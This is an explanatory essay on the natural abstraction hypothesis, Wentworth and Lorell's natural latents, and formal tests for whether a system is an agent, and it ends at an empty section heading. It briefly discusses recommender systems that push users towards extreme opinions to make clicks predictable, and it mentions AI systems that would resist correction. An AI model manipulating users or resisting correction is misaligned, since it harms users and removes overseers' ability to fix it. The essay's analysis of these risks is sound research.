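# Natural abstractions and the description of agents by how they select actions

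## What it means to describe a system as an agent

An agent is a system that selects its actions for their effects. People use the word for humans, animals, companies and some computer programs, though each can also be described in other terms, a person as a body of cells and a chess program as a list of instructions. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth conjectured that the structure of the physical world would lead very different minds to many everyday human concepts, an idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Whether "agent" is one of those concepts is an open question. It matters for work on AI because asking what a trained system is aiming at assumes that aims correspond to something real in the system.

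### One thermostat, three descriptions

An old-fashioned wall thermostat controls an electric heater with a strip of two bonded metals, which bends as the air cools until it touches a contact and current flows. A physicist could describe the device as moving electrons, giving the position and velocity of every particle and using the laws of electromagnetism to work out what happens next. An electrician would use two variables, the temperature at the strip and the state of the heater, and one rule: the heater goes on below 19.5 °C, goes off above 20.5 °C, and in between stays as it was. An occupant would just say that the thermostat keeps the room at 20 °C.

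Each of these is a level of description, which is a set of variables and rules for them. The electrician's and resident's versions are also abstractions, which are summaries that omit detail but can still be used to answer certain kinds of questions about the system. One can use the switch rule to work out when the heater will next click on, but not whether sparks will have worn the contact away in ten years. The resident knows nothing about thresholds but can still predict that an open window will make the heater run longer. That prediction still holds if an engineer replaces the metal strip with a digital sensor, but the physicist's description does not.

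The electrician's rule is a policy, a rule that gives a system's action, or the probability of each action, for every situation it can meet. It is written π(a | h), the probability of action a after the history h of everything the system has sensed and done. The thermostat needs only two parts of h, the current reading and whether the heater is on. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, uses "policy" for anything that may or may not turn out to be an agent.

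Action selection is the process that determines which action a system takes, including how the choice would change if the actions had different effects. Suppose an electrician mistakenly connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. In a cold room, the thermostat would close the contact and keep it closed, even though this makes the room colder. A person working the same switch by hand would stop within minutes. The thermostat's policy suits its purpose because an engineer once chose it for its effects, but the device itself doesn't reconsider that choice when the effects change. So the thermostat alone is a marginal agent at best, while the thermostat together with an engineer who comes back to fix the wiring is a much better one.

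Whether a system counts as an agent depends, awkwardly, on where the observer draws its boundary. Before judging, the observer has to choose a boundary, a goal and a standard of comparison, which together make up a reference frame. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

### Where the natural abstraction hypothesis came from

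Wentworth's essay *What is Abstraction?* (2019) contains a first attempt to make "summary" precise. Start with a detailed model M of some system and a set Q of queries, which are statements about the system whose probability one wants to know. The smallest adequate abstract model keeps only the answers,

M_Q = { P(q | M) : q ∈ Q },

and throws the rest away. For a gas near equilibrium, with Q restricted to large-scale measurements such as pressure, three numbers are enough: the temperature, the number of particles and the volume of the container.

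Wentworth points out a problem with his own definition. If anyone may choose Q after the fact to be whatever the map has information about, then anything is an abstraction of anything. He responds that some territories come with large sets of queries that all need roughly the same information. For example, the three gas numbers are enough to answer practically any question about later large-scale measurements. He calls such summaries natural abstractions and treats them as a property of the territory, since the detailed model determines which large classes of queries can be answered from little information.

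One commenter disputed that last step by inventing a category for DNA strings whose MD5 hash (a fixed-length number that a standard function computes from any text) is prime. Someone could test for it, and it would be useful to anybody who cared about it, so the commenter concluded that good compression depends on what you want, much as music compression exploits the defects of human ears. Someone replied that this was true but less damaging than it looks, because writing DNA with four letters helps with a very wide variety of goals, while the hash category helps with very few. That seems right about DNA, though it makes naturalness a matter of degree. Somebody would still have to show that the concept of an agent serves a similarly wide range of purposes.

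The interest in abstraction grew out of a problem about agents. Theories of rational choice usually place the agent outside its environment, where it can hold an exact model of everything and think through every course of action. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, ask what happens when the agent is part of the world it models. An exact model would then have to include every detail of the agent, so the self-model would be as big as the whole agent. They list models that span several levels among the open problems. Wentworth builds on this in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019). The agent's model is smaller than the world, so it must leave things out, and a model that leaves things out but still predicts reliably is an abstraction. The model must also support "what if" questions, because the agent has to compare actions it will never take, and the agent has to locate itself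 in the model. If it is to help people, it has to locate them too, in a world made of particles. Wentworth also claims that a solution to abstraction would mostly solve the problems of embedded agents, but he describes this as an intuition, which he illustrates and does not try to prove.

Three years later, he put the link more bluntly in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview for the AI risk research podcast AXRP: "An agent is an abstraction." There is no line in physics between an agent and its environment, so he thinks the line must be the boundary of an abstraction. His favourite example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar. A sensor molecule on its surface gains phosphate groups when it meets sugar and loses them at a steady rate. If the sugar concentration stays constant, an adaptation mechanism returns the number of phosphate groups to baseline, so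 the number tracks whether sugar is rising or falling. While sugar is rising, the cell keeps swimming. When it falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists routinely describe this as collecting information and making decisions, but the models they compute with are systems of chemical equations. Wentworth complains that nobody has a general method for getting from the equations to the goals and beliefs.

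The hypothesis, as he gave it in that interview, has three parts. First, many kinds of minds under selection pressure converge on roughly the same abstractions. Second, these are mostly the ones humans use. Third, they come mostly from information that is relevant at a distance, since little of what happens in any small region has an influence far away. For example, a water bottle contains an astronomical number of particles, but about six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation to someone across the room.

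One of Wentworth's arguments is about how children learn words. For images of n bits there are 2^(2^n) possible ways to sort pictures into "apple" and "not apple", and a learner with no prior expectations would need on the order of 2^n labelled examples to find the right one. Babies need one or two, so they must be born with, or quickly acquire, strong expectations about which groupings are likely to have names. This is good evidence against blank-slate learning but weaker evidence for natural abstractions, because babies could share these expectations simply by having similar brains. When AXRP's host asked which minds the claim covers, Wentworth answered that the mathematics did not address the question yet. He later tried to address it with his work on natural latents, which are hidden variables that observers must share under stated conditions.

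### Three claims about agents

People who call agency "natural" may mean any of three things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

- Observers converge on the concept. Minds that differ in construction and history, watching a world that contains people and bacteria, come to use roughly the same concept of an agent.
- Trained systems converge on being agents. Training, or evolution, tends to turn out systems that select their actions for their effects.
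- The agent description stays valid across levels. What one predicts from a system's goals agrees with what one predicts from its circuits or molecules.

Observers could share the concept of an agent even if training never produced one. A program trained to predict text might have an excellent concept of an agent, because agents wrote the text, but not select any of its own outputs for their effects. Conversely, evolution produced sugar-seeking bacteria long before anyone had concepts. Observers may also disagree about a system that plainly acts. *a phylogeny of agents* describes a hypothetical, fully automated firm made of many AI systems. One analyst treats the firm as a market, another as a system that predicts its inputs and acts on the predictions, and a third as a black box that maximises utility. The firm does the same things whichever analyst is right, or if all of them are.

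Agreement among observers that a system is an agent does not guarantee anything about its lower levels either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* cites a 1944 experiment in which Heider and Simmel found that people explain the movements of animated objects by beliefs and desires. This tendency is pervasive, and people show it even when nothing inside the object selects its movements, as with an animated triangle.

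*Reducing Agents* describes a robot that beats you at Connect 4 thirty-seven times in a row. Its code runs minimax, a search for the move with the best guaranteed outcome. If you cover the top of the board for a few seconds whenever the robot is about to drop a piece, it lets go anyway, fails to register that no move took place, and starts to lose. Anyone who predicted its behaviour from the goal of winning, rather than from the code, would have expected it to wait. The essay concludes that unless the agent model is at least as complex as the source code, it will predict wrongly in some situation. That is probably true, but almost no abstraction predicts correctly in every situation. The electrician's switch rule also fails if the contact rusts. A usable version of the claim about levels has to specify a range of situations and a tolerable error, and within those limits it can hold for a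 single hand-built device. The resident's thermostat, for example, stays within about half a degree of its target all winter, regardless of what training does in general or how a Martian would describe the device.

The separation matters because different hopes and fears about AI depend on different claims. People who hope to find human concepts inside a neural network need observers to converge on the same concepts. Whether to worry about AI systems pursuing goals of their own depends on what training produces. Verifying a goal by inspecting circuits requires that the description carry over between levels, which agreement among observers doesn't guarantee.

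### Why look at the selection of actions

Philosophers have more often identified agents by what goes on in their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as standard an account that owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this account, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Davidson's causal theory adds that a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. For example, I flip the switch because I want light and believe that the switch will give it. The theory specifies "in the right way" because a desire can also cause a movement that isn't intentional. A climber who wants to be rid of his partner might be so shaken by the thought that his grip fails. His desire then causes the fall, but he didn't let go on purpose. Most defenders of the theory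 also hold that the beliefs and desires must really exist as internal states with content. Davidson thought that such states require language, so only humans have them.

That test is demanding for a bacterium, and it is not obvious how to apply it to a firm or a neural network. These systems have almost no parts in common, but the actions of each may depend on what those actions bring about. If "agent" is an abstraction, it has to leave out some detail, and the obvious candidates are what the parts are made of and how they are arranged.

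Another argument starts from what people want the concept for. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Adam Shimi argues that people who call a system goal-directed care about its possible behaviours, such as whether it would resist correction. Even a definition based on internal structure would interest them because of the behaviour that structure produces. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps to predict it.

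Describing a system as an agent also requires knowing what it would do in very different surroundings, not just what it has done in the past. Altair gives the example of a policy that always keeps to the left-hand wall, which gets it out of every maze that has no loops. Someone who had watched it only in such mazes might think it had a plan. Formal tests for agents go further by also varying what the actions do.

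For any policy that performs well over a limited time, there could be a look-up table that lists the next action for every possible sequence of observations. The table would perform exactly as well as the policy without doing any planning. With ten possible observations per step and twenty steps, it would need 10^20 rows. Altair suggests excluding such tables by limiting the length of a policy's description, or by requiring good performance in environments that the table's rows do not cover. The hope is that the remaining policies would tend to have a world model (information from which the effects of actions can be predicted), a planner that proposes candidate actions, and some representation of values for choosing among the outcomes. In 2024 this was not yet even a conjecture, because the degree of agent structure, its central quantity, had no definition. Altair thought a disproof would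 be as exciting as a proof.

Two systems can also behave identically but work differently inside. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* illustrates this with finite automata, simple machines that step from state to state as they read their input. An automaton is deterministic if each input leads to exactly one next state, and non-deterministic if an input may lead to several. A deterministic automaton that emulates a non-deterministic one has non-deterministic behaviour but a deterministic mechanism.

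The difference matters once a system leaves the situations in which people have tested it. *Behavior versus structure* says that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not generalise, whereas agent-like structure does imply agent-like behaviour in general. The second claim looks too strong. The Connect 4 robot does search internally, but a hand over the board defeats it because its model of the world doesn't include hands. The first claim is hard to dispute, and Shimi concedes that knowing a system's internals is probably the only tractable way to find out what it will do. Someone who defines agents by how they select actions may therefore still have to examine a system's internals to check whether it fits the definition.

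The definition also doesn't require an agent to care about which desires move it, the trait that Harry Frankfurt thought distinguishes persons from other agents. A system could select all its actions for their effects and have no attitude towards its own goal.

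## When two observers must share an abstraction

Two people can predict the same events equally well and still explain them by different hidden causes. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when one of them can be certain that her hidden causes are computable from the other's, whatever his turn out to be. Her model must satisfy two conditions, which she can check without looking inside his model. This partly answers the question of which minds the natural abstraction hypothesis covers.

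### Mediation and redundancy

The paper calls the observers Alice and Bob. Both make predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, which could be the states of two distant regions of a gas or two batches of coin flips. Each has a probabilistic model containing latent variables, which are variables that nobody observes and that the model uses to explain what people do observe. Alice's latent is Λ_A and Bob's is Λ_B. Their models, M_A and M_B, give the same probability to every combination of observations:

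P[X₁, X₂ | M_A] = P[X₁, X₂ | M_B].

This alone hardly constrains the latents. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the problem that theories with identical testable predictions can have radically different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell avoid it by requiring more of the latents than good prediction.

They require both observers' latents to satisfy mediation. A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent once one knows Λ:

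P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ].

Early rolls of a die with unknown bias help predict later ones only because they are evidence about the bias. They would not help someone who already knew the bias.

The other condition, redundancy, is that each observable is enough to recover the latent without the other. In the exact case there are functions f₁ and f₂ with Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For example, any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle's frame is enough to give the bicycle's colour. The approximate version is

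H(Λ | X_i) ≤ ε for each i.

H is the conditional entropy, the average number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after seeing X_i. It is zero if X_i determines Λ, and one bit if Λ is still as uncertain as a fair coin flip.

A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A complete record of everything that happened mediates perfectly, and a constant is perfectly redundant, since anyone can trivially recover it from anything. Satisfying both is hard because the latent must contain all of the shared information and nothing else.

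Temperature is the paper's physical example. A gas at equilibrium in a fixed container can be divided into regions that are small but still hold an enormous number of molecules. Measuring any one region gives almost exactly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Collisions scramble the details of the molecules' motion, so once the temperature is known, the exact state of one region doesn't help predict the state of a distant one. Temperature therefore also mediates between distant regions. It mediates less well between neighbouring regions, because molecules move from one to the other.

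### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The main theorem concerns two latents, Λ and Λ′. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, Λ must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Λ′ is information that both of them have.

The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, so they must always agree. If Λ′ could take two different values for the same value of Λ, independence would leave some chance that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) differed. So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′, which means that Λ′ is a function of Λ.

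Real cases are approximate, and for these Wentworth and Lorell use a proof with diagrams. They start from X₁ ← Λ → X₂, which represents mediation, and hang one copy of Λ′ on X₁ and another on X₂. A lemma shows that hanging a copy on X_i adds at most H(Λ′ | X_i) to the error of the diagram. Λ now stands between two copies of the same variable, which is only possible to the extent that Λ determines that variable. Adding up the errors gives

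H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Here ε_med is the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ, and ε_red is the larger of the two redundancy errors. Small violations of the conditions therefore lead to a small violation of the conclusion.

In the paper's numerical example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator and ε_med = 0. The median is approximately redundant because, for most biases, both batches have the same median.

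Given the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first batch's median averages 0.058 bits. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. That has a probability of about 6%, and the doubt is then about one bit, for an average of about 0.06 bits. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero, and keeping them separate tightens the bound to 0.058 bits.

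Neither the median nor the bias is a natural latent. Under Carol's assumptions, the two batches share nearly four bits of information and the median accounts for less than one, so it is a poor mediator. The bias fails the redundancy condition because a thousand flips give no information about its fifth decimal place. Wentworth and Lorell list the bias of a die, over two batches of 500 rolls, among their informal examples of natural latents, but it would have to be rounded to satisfy their entropy condition. Coarse rounding leaves the batches correlated, while fine rounding creates more boundaries at which estimates from the two batches can disagree.

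### What Alice can guarantee

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so by the theorem Alice's latent is a function of his, whatever else his model contains. A natural latent is the smallest mediator in the sense that it is a function of any other mediator, and the largest redundant variable in the sense that any other redundant variable is a function of it. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can compute the other's, so their concepts differ only in labelling.

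The gas illustrates both parts of this. Bob might track the path of every molecule between the two regions. This mediator is far more detailed than necessary, but Bob can calculate the temperature from it. Someone else might record only whether the gas is above 50 °C, which can be measured in either region and follows from the temperature.

No weaker conditions would guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which mediates trivially because X₁ has no variation left to correlate with X₂ once it is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also choose X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ alone as well. Together, these requirements are the redundancy condition. The argument must assume that Alice's latent mediates, because otherwise she could choose a constant, which is a function of any latent Bob might choose.

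Wentworth and Lorell hope scientists could use this to ensure that their concepts carry over to future theories. If an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory accounts for all the interaction between them, then any natural latent of the old theory can be computed from the new one.

However, "computable from" describes only what information is present, not how it is arranged or how hard it is to extract. The theorem would still apply if the temperature were scrambled across a million variables in Bob's model and the decoding function were too long for anyone to run. Someone searching a neural network for a human concept would know that the network contained the information, but not where it was or whether the network used it.

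The paper gives two informal arguments for the stronger idea that minds will actually use natural latents. The first is that a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel has reason to keep only the smallest mediator. The second is that a system that must not depend on any single input has reason to track what many inputs have in common. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a theorem. The paper also cites measured similarity between neural networks, which is separate evidence.

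### When no natural latent exists

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ obey some deterministic constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are independent given the value of f₁(X₁). In a table with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂, the cells for combinations that can occur must form rectangular blocks that share no rows or columns, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent within each block. The natural latent is the label of the block.

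If every combination of X₁ and X₂ values has some chance of occurring, the whole table is one block, and the only possible exact natural latent is a constant. A constant qualifies only if X₁ and X₂ are independent. Almost any measurement noise makes every combination possible in a real system, so in practice the interesting natural latents are approximate.

Three single flips of a coin with unknown bias don't have even a good approximate natural latent. Each flip holds one bit, so anything recoverable from the first flip is either nearly constant or nearly equivalent to that flip. A constant leaves the flips correlated, and the first flip's outcome can't be recovered from the others. Grouping many flips into two large batches helps a great deal, because each batch then gives a decent estimate of the bias. Wentworth and Lorell generally recommend such grouping because their error bounds get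 worse as the number of separate observables grows.

Grouping helps only if a part of the system is informative about the whole. A single atom isn't enough to identify an animal as a dog, because the same atom in the same state could belong to a cat. A larger piece might be enough, particularly if it contains DNA. A precisely engineered machine may have no such piece, because the position of one arm might be compatible with several different states of the whole. Abstractions that exist only in the arrangement of the parts are a difficulty for the theory, and many everyday concepts seem to be of this kind.

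### The earlier version: information at a distance

Before natural latents, Wentworth based his account on the information that stays relevant at a distance, as in his AXRP interview. A fair model is a message whispered down a long line of people, X₁ → X₂ → … → X_n, where each person hears only the one before. The information that X_n shares with X₁ can shrink at each step but never grow, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Whatever information remains after a long distance must pass from each person to the next almost undamaged, so one could read it off at any point along the line.

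An isolated gas comes close to redundancy. Its total energy is conserved, while collisions soon make the molecules' starting positions useless for prediction. *Natural Latents* gives a version of this example. If one component of a randomly changing system almost certainly stays fixed for T steps while the rest gets thoroughly mixed, the fixed component should be an approximate natural latent between the system's states at the start and at the end.

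In the newer theory, X₁ and X₂ can be any two observables, near or far, so the long line isn't needed. The error terms measure how well the conditions hold at a finite separation, whereas the older account was cleanest in the limit of infinite distance.

### A gap in the theory and its repair

The rounding problem with Carol's coin led to a harder one. Wentworth and Lorell had originally used a looser kind of redundancy, in which neither observable adds anything about the latent once one knows the other:

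I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε,

where I(A; B | C) is the information that A and B share given C. They call a latent that satisfies this, together with mediation, a stochastic natural latent, and one that satisfies the entropy condition a deterministic natural latent. One reader's illustration was a cold room in which the mirror fogs up and people get goose pimples. If both happen below about the same temperature, then someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing further about the temperature from anyone's skin. They still don't know what the temperature is. Temperature is a stochastic natural latent here, and "cold enough for fog" is roughly the deterministic one.

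Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, but they give a weaker guarantee. In an earlier draft, from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell asked only when one observer could "faithfully" express her latents in terms of the other's, and did not promise an exact function. It would be convenient if the existence of a stochastic natural latent always implied that a comparably good deterministic one existed. This is true with zero error, because the block label is deterministic and the stochastic versions are the same label with irrelevant noise added. The open question was whether it remains true when some error is allowed.

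In August 2025 the pair announced a proof that it does, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but the proof was wrong. Two researchers who sign as Alfred and Jeremy write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they spent about 20 hours working through it, hoping to improve its bound, before they found a fatal flaw in one step. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until it was clear that the error in that step could grow without limit.

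They still believed the claim. They searched numerically for cases where the best deterministic latent had a much larger total error than the best stochastic one, with each total being the sum of the latent's three errors. The largest ratio they found was about 1.82 for observables with two values and about 1.79 for observables with three. Alfred and Jeremy also came close to a proof for the special case of two-valued observables that take each value half the time.

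The original announcement now begins with a notice that the invalid step could not be repaired and that a new proof followed a year later. The new proof, from August 2026, took about a month's work with large language models and is written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks each step of a proof. Another researcher, who had independently written the conjecture in Lean, confirmed that the proof covers that version too. The proof shows that, for any distribution over finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most C times that of any stochastic latent. The first proven value of C was 1,771, and contributors later reduced it to 96.

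The claim now looks true, but the proven constant is too large for many uses. With C at 1,771, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 1.8 bits, which is useless if the latent holds only a bit or two. With C at 96, the bound is about 0.1 bits. The translation theorem doesn't depend on the claim or the constant, because the September 2025 paper assumes the entropy condition directly. They affect how many of the latents found in practice the theorem covers.

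### How far the assumptions reach

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. The paper's error terms cover mediation and redundancy but not agreement, and near-agreement isn't always enough. Suppose Bob allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of some upheaval whose exact form would take a million bits to describe, and Alice allows none. Their predictions are almost the same, but this possibility can add a thousand bits to Bob's uncertainty. The paper's own example of Newtonian gravity and general relativity doesn't meet the assumption, because their predictions agree only approximately even where both work well.

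A large gap in capability between two observers also seriously limits which abstractions they can share. If a gas starts out hotter at one end and then reaches equilibrium, faint correlations between distant molecules still carry traces of the starting state. Nobody can compute with them, so human models treat distant regions as independent given the temperature. A being with unlimited computing power could use the correlations to predict better than people can. It could still work out the temperature from either region, but for that being temperature would no longer be everything the regions share. Similarly, an AI system that forecasts people far better than people do might be able to compute the human psychological concepts that are redundant in its own model, but have no reason to treat them as complete.

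The requirement that Bob's latents mediate is milder. If they leave half a bit of correlation between X₁ and X₂, the bound gets worse by half a bit. However, this requirement means that the guarantee applies to his latents taken together. If Bob explains the weather with ten thousand variables, Alice's concept may be a function of all of them and match no single one.

The observers must agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂. I think most of the difficulty is in this requirement, which would have been easy to miss if the paper had not flagged it.

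Two thermometers in the same room show how natural latents depend on the choice of variables. Each reads the true temperature plus its own random error. If X₁ and X₂ are the two readings, the temperature is approximately a natural latent between them. If X₁ is instead the sum of the readings and X₂ their difference, the pair still contains the same information, but the temperature cancels out of the difference, so it is no longer redundant. If the temperature and the errors follow bell curves, with errors of equal spread, the sum and the difference are independent, and the only natural latent is a constant.

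Many observers will share a division by space and time, because eyes, thermometers and cameras each occupy one place at a time. This is a good reason to expect them to share the abstraction of temperature. It helps less with agents, whose parts can be scattered and whose behaviour unfolds over years. To treat a goal as a latent variable, for example, someone still has to choose stretches of behaviour that are each long enough to reveal the goal and are independent of one another once the goal is known.

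## Identifying an agent from how it selects actions

A goal can be a latent variable behind a system's decisions only if the system has a goal. Researchers have proposed several tests for whether a system has one, based on how it selects its actions rather than what it is made of. Three of these tests are defined mathematically in enough detail to apply to simple cases, such as a thermostat or a mouse looking for cheese, and they sometimes give different answers.

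### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would switch to another policy if their actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't grow if someone widened the pipe.

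The test needs two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as which way a mouse turns. Mechanism variables describe the rules behind those events, such as the mouse's policy, or how often the mouse ends up on the right after turning right. An experimenter changes one mechanism while holding the others except the policy fixed, makes sure the mouse can learn about the change, and records whether its policy changes.

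In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows this switches to left. With the 0.9 unchanged, it also switches if it knows the ice will make it slip three quarters of the time, because choosing left is then more likely to take it right.

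The mouse's policy depends on both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse only cares about the ice because of the cheese. The experimenter can show this by handing out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, which leaves the mouse no reason to adapt to the ice. Kenton and colleagues count a variable as a goal only if the policy still responds to the variable's mechanism after the experimenter has cut off the variable's downstream effects.

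The test also checks that the policy changes because of what the actions do. Suppose that rewiring a heater sends a surge through its thermostat and welds the contact shut. The thermostat's policy has changed, but the test doesn't count this as adaptation, because the surge would have welded the contact even if the thermostat no longer controlled anything. The output is a diagram that marks some variables as decisions and others as goals, and groups them into agents.

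A miswired thermostat is a borderline case. Its policy stays the same after someone alters the heater to cool the room, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if the designer knew about the altered heater before designing the thermostat, they would make the contact close when the room is too warm. They would have no reason to prefer either version if the contact controlled nothing, so the policy changes because of the contact's effect on the room's temperature. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent.

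This kind of adaptation differs from feedback, though the two are easy to confuse. *Feedback is central to agency* describes agents as devices whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour. A thermostat fits this description, since the heat it switches on eventually makes it switch off. But its policy stays fixed throughout, and the causal test requires the policy itself to change.

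The reasoning about the thermostat also applies to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. A policy that has finished training generally doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects, so it isn't an agent by this test. But training would have produced a different policy if actions had had different effects, so the policy and its training together are an agent. In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat this partly as a matter of timescale. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. The observer chooses how much of a system's history to include, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that every judgement about agency depends on such choices.

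The diagrams can expose mistakes in safety arguments. Recommender systems may nudge people towards extreme opinions because extreme opinions make their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that changing the user's real opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually fit such models to data on how past users reacted to recommendations. If people reacted differently, the model would change, and so would the system's policy. The system would then be adapting to how its recommendations influence people, which the remedy was supposed to prevent.

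Another example is a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The test identifies two agents, an actor whose goal is a high score from the critic and a critic whose goal is accurate predictions. If the analysis leaves out the critic's variables, the test identifies a single agent whose goal is reward. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings.

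Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent responds optimally to every change. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds real decisions if someone changes something the agent cares about and can learn of, but it may also label other variables as decisions. A failure to adapt is therefore hard to interpret, because the mouse may not want the cheese or may not have noticed that someone moved it.

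### Comparing a goal with a fixed rule

Often nobody can rewire the system, but the method Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe in *Agents and Devices* needs only a record of what it sensed and did. Like Shimi, they build on Dennett's view of agents. They compare two kinds of explanation for the record. A device explanation is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent explanation consists of a goal and the best actions for reaching it, with an allowance for some mistakes.

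Each family assigns a probability to the recorded actions, found by averaging over its members. If M_agent and M_device are these probabilities, and an observer starts out thinking the two families equally likely, then Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

One test of this method used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, there are 24 situations and 4^24 (about 300 trillion) possible deterministic rules. Described as an agent, the triangle has one of four possible goals, one for each balloon.

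The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability each explanation assigned to the triangle's moves. Lower values are better, and a difference of one unit is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| Behaviour | Cost as device | Cost as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
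| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another (goal fixed) | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same moves (goal may switch) | 64.5 | 30.3 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favors the agent explanation by odds of about 940 to 1. The inefficient route to the blue balloon favors it much more strongly, by nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon is hard to reach and simple reactions would rarely lead there. The comparison also correctly classifies the wall-follower as a device, though someone who saw only its path might think it was trying to avoid walls.

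The last two rows show that the result depends on which kinds of agents the observer considers. The triangle makes the same moves in both, but it looks like a device if agents must keep one goal and like an agent if they can change goals. The formula also only compares the two explanations, so it can favor one even when both are poor. It gives the random walk a 0.92 probability of being a device, but a model that chooses uniformly among four moves would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better (lower) than either explanation.

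Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that one could reasonably describe as having a goal. The rule "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as long as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting", so neither explanation has much advantage.

A clearer disagreement with the causal test concerns AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One of its parts is a neural network that picks moves without any search. A full description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its play well, so Orseau and colleagues see a strong case for describing it as an agent. Under the causal test, the trained network alone is not an agent, because it would presumably keep playing ordinary Go and lose if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. The goal summarizes the network's behavior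 well under the usual rules, but the causal test is a better guide to what it would do under different ones.

Kenton and colleagues have two objections to the comparison. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for any goal to shorten it. The comparison is also based only on what the system actually did, so the rock in the pipe may count as an agent.

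Allowing every possible computer program as a device also creates a problem, because one of those programs is a general planner that takes a goal and works out the actions. Any agent can then be written as a device by adding the planner, so the agent explanation's advantage is at most the length of the planner's description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would give the planner a large penalty. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that they tested only the small grid, and introduces a related method for more complex environments.

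### Scoring how well a goal predicts the actions

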